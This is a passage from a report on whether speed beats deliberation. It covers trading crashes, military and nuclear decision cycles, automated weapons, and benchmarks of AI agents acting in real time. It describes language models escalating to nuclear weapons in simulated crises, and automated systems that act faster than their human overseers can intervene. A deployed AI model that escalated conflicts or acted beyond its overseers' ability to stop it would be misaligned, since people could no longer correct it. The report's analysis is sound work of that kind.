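Now a cheap signal appears that is right 70% of the time. Traders act on it at once, moving the price to $107 if the signal is good and to $103 if it is bad. If the share is really worth $110, the analyst who buys afterwards gains $3 seven times in ten and $7 three times in ten, or $4.20 on average. Selling a share that is really worth $100 gains the same average amount. The research no longer covers its cost, so the analyst stops doing it. Early prices are now wrong by $4.20 on average instead of $5, but later prices,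 which used to be right, are now also wrong by $4.20.

In an earlier draft, Dugast and Foucault (2017) draw the same contrast between the short run, when cheap early signals make prices more informative, and the long run, when they may not. Another version adds an exception for very unreliable raw information. In the example, a signal right only 55% of the time would leave the analyst $4.95 per share, enough to pay for the research.

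The analyst in this model adapts by giving up research that is no longer profitable. Selection can also work against shallow research. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) presents a later model in which abundant data can lead quantitative fund managers to search less hard for precise signals. When it does, their results become more uneven and investors give them less money.

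### The case for fast traders

Other research finds that fast trading makes prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites a study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan in which high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. It also cites Carrion's finding that prices absorb market-wide information sooner on days with more high-frequency trading. Weller could also be right, because trading programs can spread known information quickly while discouraging people from looking for more.

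*Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity* is harder to reconcile with Weller's result. It finds that algorithmic trading encourages the production of new information, that company managers learn from this information when deciding what to invest in, and that their companies then perform better. Weller's measure is more relevant to research because it is based directly on what prices reveal before an announcement, but the net effect on research remains unsettled.

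Trading has also become much cheaper since computers replaced people on trading floors. According to the studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite, most of the drop seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. So the savings are weak evidence that gaining the last few microseconds has been useful.

Slow investors have survived this. Nearly 80% of London's trading volume took place outside races, and participants other than the six leading firms supplied most of the offers that the winners took. A pension fund that buys a share to hold for ten years can easily afford half a basis point. Its return depends mostly on what the company does in those years, and a rival can't take that return by trading 10 microseconds earlier.

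### When errors outrun people

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

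At 2:32 p.m., with markets already falling, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. From 2:41 through 2:44, the price fell by about 3%. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

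At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The same fund company had earlier sold a similar quantity, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The fund used a cruder rule on 6 May, but the report gives no sign that it was trying to beat a rival. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, finds that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved as they had on the three previous days. The SEC's Gregg Berman, describing the inquiry in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), agrees that they did not directly cause it, but says they didn't steady prices either. The crash is therefore better evidence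 about how fast programs react to one another than about whether careful traders lose to hasty ones.

It also counts against solving the problem by having each firm stop and think. As share prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that people could check what was happening. Berman reports that the firms could not tell whether the prices were real or a fault in the data. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped or pulled back that some shares had almost no buyers left. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The five-second stop in the futures market had halted everyone at once, so nobody had to trade in a market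 that the others had left.

Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked whether this program had filled a customer's order, without retesting the program. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old program's switch, but a technician missed one of eight servers and nobody checked the work.

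At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails that named the old program. They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it or sound an alarm. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old program there as well.

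Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Each minute of oversight latency, the time between a harmful action and an overseer stopping it, cost Knight about $10 million on average. Even if staff had stopped the system within one minute, nearly 90,000 trades would have gone through at that average rate. Knight had people overseeing the system, but at this speed only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. The SEC says that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

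The order does not mention anyone rushing, but the new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme with a fixed start date. Knight bore most of the loss, and its parent merged with GETCO, another trading firm, the following July. Markets may punish carelessness in this way, but a single merger can't show how reliably they do.

### Applying the four questions

Sniping stale quotes meets three of the four conditions for a contest that rewards haste. The payoff depends on the order of arrival. Extra thought at the moment of action adds little, because the price difference is obvious to everyone. The opportunity is usually gone within a fraction of a millisecond. The fourth condition, which concerns who bears the cost of errors, is only partly met. A firm loses money on its own bad trades, which gives it a reason to test its program, but it bears only part of the damage when several programs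 together disrupt a market.

For long-term investing, the answers differ on every question except perhaps the last. A late buyer can usually still buy, research can completely change the decision, and the opportunity may last for weeks or years. Yet long-term investors and high-frequency traders use the same exchange and often trade the same shares, so anyone using the test should apply it to a particular decision rather than to "finance" or "trading" as a whole.

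Weller's result and the model of cheap early signals point to an effect that the test can miss. Quick traders can take part of the profit from weeks of research by moving the price first, even though their own races are measured in microseconds. It is therefore worth asking whether fast actors use up the reward that pays for slow work, even if the two never compete for the same trade.

### What carries over to AI agents

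One second is more than 12,000 times the average margin in a London race, so a language model that takes that long to answer can't win one by reasoning about each trade. It can still help design the fast program that does the trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies on trading with language models, and one of the main uses it describes is searching for formulas that predict returns. A model can spend hours proposing and testing such formulas, and a simple program can then apply the best one in microseconds.

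The survey is less informative about whether slower agents make money when they trade for themselves. Of the 80 systems whose trades researchers tested on past data, in simulation or in live markets, only 47 have explicit trading costs, and only 47 have a description of how orders are carried out. If a test lets a model buy at the price it saw before it began to think, the result omits the effect of being slow. Xia and colleagues list latency among the main remaining obstacles.

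Being faster than rivals should also matter wherever AI agents compete for something that goes to the first to ask, such as a scarce booking or an underpriced advertising slot. The danger of many participants withdrawing at once may carry over too, and could be worse if many agents run on the same model and stop for the same reason. Any agent that acts faster than its supervisors can find a fault faces the same difficulties as Knight. The US rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous or excessive orders before they reach the market, and an order from a language model can be as erroneous as one from forgotten code.

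Trading is unusual in other ways. A firm that enters hundreds of races a day in each share soon learns whether its program works in ordinary conditions, while an AI agent on long and varied tasks may meet each situation only once. Deliberating at design time is harder for such an agent's designers because they have far fewer results to learn from. Some mistakes an agent can make, such as disclosing a private file, also can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the Flash Crash a few hours later. And much of the work that companies give to AI agents has no queue, so a company that wants a software fault repaired by Friday can let several agents work until Thursday and keep the best repair.

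## What military decision cycles show

John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, developed a theory of winning through speed in the 1970s. Air University Press later published his briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). In his account, each side in a fight observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps.

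Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's decision loop. Suppose one side completes a cycle in 10 seconds and the other in 30. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw, the faster side has acted three times, and the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd expected the slower side to become confused, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others. In his theory, the faster side damages the slower side's judgement, because careful thought about an outdated picture is of little use. This doesn't happen in a trading race, where the fast firm takes the prize but leaves the slow firm's judgement intact.

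His evidence is his reading of military history, including Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and the battles between American F-86 fighters and Soviet-built MiG-15s over Korea. He picked these examples to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often the faster side loses.

Several of Boyd's admirers think armed forces have oversimplified his ideas. Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, complains in *Shaping and Adapting* of a growing emphasis on absolute speed and efficiency at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness. In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, distinguishes quickness from raw speed and warns that focusing on absolute speed can mislead people. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, adds that rapidity includes knowing when to slow down.

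On this reading, orientation matters more than the speed of the whole loop. A crew that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter gains nothing by completing the other steps faster. Good orientation can also be fast. Boyd wanted people to make useful practices intuitive before they needed them, which is a human version of design-time deliberation.

### What sets the pace

Boyd's theory applies best where each side's time to act depends on the other side's speed. Many military decisions have a different clock.

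| Decision | What sets the pace | What deciding faster than the rival adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | The missile's flight time | Nothing, once the interceptor can launch in time |
| Stopping a cyberattack | How fast the hostile software spreads | Little, once the defender can contain it in time |
| Choosing targets to strike | Often the commander's own plan, sometimes a target that is about to move | A lot against a mobile launcher, little against a building |
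| Retaliating with nuclear weapons | The flight time of the attacker's missiles, if the defender's weapons might not survive | Very little |

Missile defence has a short, fixed deadline. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away. The missile arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 30 seconds at 900. A person who needs 20 seconds to approve each interception could approve one in time at either speed, but not five in a row. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers group 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated defences against such attacks since at least the 1980s. On American warships, people switch on the automatic mode, and the system then fires by itself.

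Within a single battle, the deadline is fixed once a missile is in the air. Over years, however, better defences give an enemy a reason to build faster missiles, so two countries can gradually shorten each other's deadlines.

Cyber conflict can move faster than people on either side can respond, and much depends on how weapons were designed beforehand. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), also by Scharre, compares two cyber weapons. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, had infected computers in 150 countries by 2010, but several built-in safeguards kept it from doing damage there. The Russian worm NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. The care taken in designing the two weapons explains more about the damage than their speed does.

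A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Suppose a government facing a half-hour attack needs five minutes to detect and check it and another five to send an order and launch, which leaves its leader 20 minutes to decide. If better software cuts detection and checking to two minutes, the leader has 23. A rival that buys the same software doesn't take any of those minutes away. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that faster detection in early warning could give leaders more time for slower, more deliberate thinking.

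A leader whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack doesn't have to launch them before the incoming missiles land. The pressure to launch by then comes from the fear of losing the weapons on the ground, which can also turn a crisis into a relative race in which each side considers striking first. Horowitz therefore expects governments that trust their second strike (their ability to retaliate after an attack) to take fewer risks with AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion.

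AI could weaken that trust by helping to track mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that the tracking will soon be good enough for a disarming attack, since the launchers can move before a strike arrives and watching the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors. But a government that fears such tracking may act on that fear whether or not the tracking works.

### How a flash war would happen

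Scharre has made the best-known argument that speed will push people out of military decisions. In "A Million Mistakes a Second" (*Foreign Policy*, 2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict the way trading programs worsened the Flash Crash. Each side's machines would react to the other's, and the fighting would grow before any commander could step in.

Suppose two automated systems exchange attacks, and each takes two seconds to decide on a reply and two to deliver it, which makes 15 replies in a minute. If every reply is 20% stronger than the attack it answers, the attacks are about 15 times as strong after that minute. If every reply is 20% weaker, they shrink to less than 4% of their original strength. Speed therefore doesn't cause escalation by itself, but it lets any tendency the designers built in, or failed to notice, compound before anyone can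 correct it.

Governments could build machines capable of starting a war that none of them wants. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to become safer make others less safe. Scharre draws on Robert Work, who asked as US deputy secretary of defence what the United States would do if its rivals used "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. A country that fears being slow automates more, which gives its rival the same fear. Scharre thinks people and machines together would make the best decisions with the technology of the time, so each side could end up making worse decisions than before without gaining a lasting advantage.

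He also points out that political leaders would then command forces that act faster than the leaders can decide. In Boyd's terms, the forces would be operating inside their own government's decision cycle, which is what the government wanted them to do to the enemy.

A market regulator can stop all trading at once. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, there is no good way to call a timeout in war. Two enemies could agree in advance on a pause, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it.

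### When weapons are slower than decisions

The main objection is that weapons take time to arrive. In the example above, a person who takes two minutes to approve each reply lengthens each exchange from 4 seconds to 122, so automation makes the fight about 30 times faster. If the weapons are missiles that fly for ten minutes, an exchange takes 602 seconds with automatic decisions and 720 with human approval. Removing human approval then saves less than a fifth of the time, and anyone who wants to halt the escalation has ten minutes after each launch to try.

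The danger of a flash war is greatest where weapons act almost immediately, as in cyber operations, close-range drone fights, and attacks with directed-energy weapons such as lasers. It is smallest between distant countries armed with intercontinental missiles, because the flight time gives commanders time to check a warning, and the risk of a false alarm gives them good reason to do so.

The objection doesn't defeat the whole argument, because a fast conflict can lead to a slower one. An automated cyber operation might disable part of an early-warning network, and the other side could interpret this as preparation for a nuclear attack. Horowitz writes that leaders may also fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, before any missile has landed, or authorize commanders in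 advance to launch. But he notes that countries' nuclear plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options.

Some strategists have concluded that the response itself needs automating. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 argument by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on AI. The Soviet Union built a related system called Perimeter, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to other commanders. The best argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation is certain has less reason to hurry. But warning systems have produced false alarms, and nobody has real data on nuclear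 attacks with which to train a better one.

No flash war has happened, and Horowitz finds no evidence that could settle how AI will affect nuclear risk. Past decisions under time pressure are the closest substitute for such evidence.

### Three decisions made in minutes

One night in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to report to his superiors. As Scharre told the story to 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew that new systems often failed. He also thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the crews of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction, which was correct.

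Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he distrusted the warning system, though the delay while he checked the radars also helped. He also decided quickly, and orientation made his decision a good one, because he drew on knowledge of the satellites and American strategy that the system did not contain. He may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

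On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military planes used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, and two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

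The US Navy's investigation found that crew members reported the aircraft descending towards the ship, while the ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing, as an airliner would. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. Haste and a wrong orientation led to the mistake, and in this case more trust in the machine's data would have helped. The captain also had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, the crew of another American ship, the USS Stark, had failed to stop two missiles from an Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died.

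Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly was not working, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. US Army training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

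Haste and trust in the machine both contributed to the loss of the Tornado. CNAS points out that people were in the loop in both incidents, but automation had left them without a good understanding of how the system worked. After the second incident, the US military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. Horowitz describes a similar swing from too much trust to too little as a common pattern with new technology.

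In all three cases, the time limit came from a missile's supposed flight time or an aircraft's approach, not from a race to decide before an enemy did, so a faster enemy decision-maker would have changed nothing. The presence of a person did not determine the outcome either. Petrov had independent knowledge and a second source to check, while the Patriot crew had mainly the system's own classification. An approval step adds little deliberation if the approver can see only the machine's conclusion.

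### Are people any better?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), international law professor Kevin Jon Heller attacks the assumption that human judgement in combat is worth protecting. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall well short of this, most of all in dangerous and uncertain situations. Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

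He also argues that such a weapon doesn't decide anything, because it follows targeting rules that people gave it, so a person has already made the choice to kill. He would replace "meaningful human control" of weapons in use with "meaningful human certification". In this report's terms, he wants to move the deliberation to design time.

The Vincennes case fits his argument well, because the people erred even though the ship's data were right. Petrov's case fits it badly, because a fixed program would have needed a rule for a situation its designers had not foreseen. A modern language model might reason about why anyone would launch only five missiles, as Scharre's interviewer suggested, but it would need training or testing on an event that has never happened.

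Heller is persuasive about the ordinary case and less so about flash war. A weapon that obeys the law more often than a soldier can still react badly to another country's secret weapon, which no one could include in its tests. Unlike soldiers, who make mistakes one at a time, thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake in the same minute. His evidence counts as much against rushed approval as against human control. If people judge worst under stress and time pressure, a person with ten seconds to approve a strike is a weak safeguard. A commander can either remove that person or give them more time.

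### Targeting at a chosen tempo

An army can often take more time to decide when the target is a building or a person asleep at home. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. Six intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

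If the officers' account is right, the 20-second checks resulted from a demand for more targets, not from any enemy decision. Checking 37,000 names for five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, or roughly eight working days for 50 analysts. Hurrying would therefore have saved the army little time, though five minutes might still be far too short. The faster checking would also be adaptation rather than selection, because the same army lowered its own standard.

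American targeting has sped up as well. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and helps find targets. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to accept or reject. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

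Speed may decide whether a strike succeeds against a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. The same staff can work just as fast on targets that will still be there tomorrow, but this gains them little and removes most of their chance to catch a mistake. A rule that sets review time by how long the target will last would separate the urgent cases from the ones that can wait.

### Speed as American policy

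US policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but not for weapons in general. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, committed the US to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use or stop using nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, reissued in January 2023, calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may be only a decision to switch on a ship's automatic defences. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers nevertheless value human judgement and tend to say they want humans in the loop.

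Since then, the Pentagon has put more weight on speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to build "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. In his memorandum, he described military AI as a race and set a goal of putting new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He explicitly accepted worse checking in return for speed, judging that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

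This policy is mainly about how fast the military acquires AI, and much less about how fast a weapon fires. The same is true of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that has not kept up with technology. An internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), gives the command the task of rapidly building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces. The memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come.

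Buying quickly can still remove deliberation, because much of the thinking about a design happens during testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 US servicemembers in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No rival was about to field a better tiltrotor, so armed forces also skip tests for reasons other than racing pressure.

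Scharre himself supports faster adoption of AI. In his CNAS commentary, he argues that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold AI back more than ethical rules do, and that the Pentagon's methods for checking that AI works will need to catch up. Wars between major powers are rare, so armies seldom learn whether a fast system beats a careful one, and they can keep a bad rule for decades. Meanwhile, fear of a faster rival can lead them to buy faster systems whether or not the speed is useful.

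### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in the place of national leaders. In each simulation, eight countries, all run by the same model, chose actions over 14 turns. The study tested five models, which are now several generations old. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

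*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Telling the models that the president's advisers were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to their choices.

Newer models still do not seem reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a known final turn.

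These rates are weak evidence of how often a real government would escalate on a model's advice, because a model in a game has no cities to lose and the game's designers choose which actions are available. The effect of the final turn is more informative. Payne's deadline changed what a model could still gain by waiting, and the model became more aggressive even though it had as long as before to think about each move.

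## What AI agents do when the clock runs

In Payne's simulated crises, nothing changed while a model decided on its next move. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) for web agents, text games, customer support and coding also pause while the model decides.

An agent that thinks for ten minutes gets the same score as one that acts in half a second if both choose the same action. That is reasonable for a task like repairing software by Friday, but misleading for one like buying a concert ticket, because tickets may sell out while the agent is thinking.

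### Charging for thought

In a real-time test, the world keeps moving while the agent thinks. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference in a formula for the total reward:

r = Σ R(a(t+Δ) | E(t+Δ))

An agent that observes the world at time t and takes Δ to respond acts at time t+Δ. Its reward depends on the state of the environment at that later time, and its total reward is the sum over all its decisions. A test that pauses the environment while the agent responds would judge the same action against what the agent saw at time t, so the delay would not affect the reward.

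*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. Turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake was one square further down, and turning left led it into a deadly decoy.

Real seconds are an awkward measure, because a busy server can make a good model look slow. Some tests therefore count tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one after another. The delay is then

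Δ = n / κ

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, and κ is the number of tokens that use up one second of simulated time. At 64 tokens per second, the rate in one of the tests below, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost almost 16 seconds.

### Speed without judgement

Kang and colleagues compared open Qwen2.5 models in a trading simulation and in the fighting game Street Fighter. The models had from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models usually decide better but answer more slowly. Compressing a model, by storing its parameters with fewer bits, makes it faster, but too much compression ruins its answers. The experiment varied model size and compression rather than reasoning time, so it is only indirect evidence about deliberation.

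In the simulation, agents started with $10,000 and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares at prices from one day in August 2024. Faster agents got better prices. The uncompressed 14-billion-parameter model took 1,302 milliseconds per decision and gained 17.2%. With light compression, it took 713 milliseconds and gained 26.5%. Slightly heavier compression cut the time to 623 milliseconds but halved the gain, and with more compression the model earned nothing. The 7-billion-parameter models took between 386 and 619 milliseconds, and all lost money.

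These returns are noisy. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in speed by 8 milliseconds lost 7.3% and 12.9%. The simulation also let a late agent trade at a worse price, while on a real exchange it would often not get to trade at all. The results do show that a faster model with poor judgement can lose money faster, but they apply to a contest among language models, not to high-frequency trading.

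Speed mattered more in Street Fighter, where a lightly compressed 3-billion-parameter model did best, taking 195 milliseconds per action. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took only 142 milliseconds but came well behind, partly because the game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gains nothing. Against its own uncompressed version, the 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of matches when compressed enough to act in 200 milliseconds, but only 12.5% when compressed further to act in 178.

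Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with models from 2026. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It scores progress from 0 to 100. Several of the models are decision models, which rate the options on a list instead of writing an answer. The table shows six of the thirteen models.

| Model | Type | Average response time | Score with the game running | Cost per task |
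|---|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 0.25 seconds | 7.4 | not given |
| Jev | Decision | 0.52 seconds | 13.5 | $0.01 |
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.82 seconds | 16.6 | not given |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.60 seconds | 6.0 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Language | 7.72 seconds | 2.4 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language | 18.97 seconds | 1.5 | $0.51 |

StartLux 27B had the best score of the thirteen models, and JevK5 4B, the fastest, scored less than half as much. Models that took several seconds to answer achieved almost nothing. But when the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol beat JevK5 4B in five of the six game types, so its low score with the game running was mostly due to delay.

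### When more reasoning lowers the score

A more direct test of deliberation varies how much the same model reasons. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with e-mail, a calendar, a taxi app and other software. In one timed task, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

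More reasoning helped GPT-5 on tasks that mainly required carrying out instructions in the right order. It completed 32% of them with minimal reasoning, 53% with low and 69% with high. On the timed tasks, its completion rate fell as reasoning increased, from 5.2% with minimal to 2.3% with low and 0% with high.

Froger and colleagues then reran the timed tasks without counting the time a model spent generating its answers. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 34.4% of the tasks, up from 0%, so the delay had made it fail every task it could otherwise complete. It still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks, and generating answers faster would not have fixed those failures.

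Reasoning didn't always hurt performance on the timed tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% with extended thinking and 8.1% without it, a difference too small to matter. Thinking can save time when it prevents wasted actions. With it, the model generated more tokens at each step but took fewer steps.

The models in these Gaia2 results date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Pan's similarly named benchmark, tested 12 more recent models in October 2026. The test had 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without paying more than $3,600, and 20 games. With the clock running in real time, the best success rate was 44%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable model, but it completed only 36% of the tasks on all three attempts.

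Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused while it reasoned and 14% when the environment kept running. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. When the clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens generated, instead of running in real time, the two scores rose to 30% and 34%, so slow servers explain only part of the drop. How much they explain depends on the rate chosen, because at a higher rate the same reasoning would use less time on the clock.

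Tang and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six of the models. More reasoning raised all six scores when the environment paused while the model reasoned, and had mixed effects when the environment kept running. GPT-6 Astra got its leading result at high effort, while a version of Jev that responded in under a second completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts. Jev had the advantage over a slower reasoning model in Pan's games, but Tang's benchmark consists mostly of web tasks, where understanding the instructions matters more.

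In the games, people were faster and more successful than the AI agents, which is surprising given the worry that people will lose out because they are slow. The 27 volunteers acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72% of the time. The agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action, and the best one succeeded 32% of the time. On the web tasks, the volunteers were slower than the agents and succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

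Most of these tests impose fixed deadlines; the cars in a game, for example, don't speed up when the agent does. In Street Fighter, however, models compete against each other, so what matters is how fast a model is relative to its opponent. The tests also measure only success, so they provide little evidence about whether a hurried agent behaves less safely.

### Thinking and acting at the same time

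An agent can act before it finishes thinking. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared three agent designs in three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced after the agent had generated a set number of tokens. If the agent had not chosen an action by then, its character stood still or continued in the same direction.

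The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, a model without extended reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that could spend several steps of the game reasoning before producing a plan. The third design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 kept planning, and near the end of each step V3 chose an action using the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning.

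As the time allowed per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent always answered in time and scored 0.39 at every speed. But its score fell from 0.89 on the easiest games to 0.15 on the hardest, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent foresaw the trap but hit a wall because it was reasoning about an old position. AgileThinker avoided both mistakes by using the warning about the trap together with the snake's current position.

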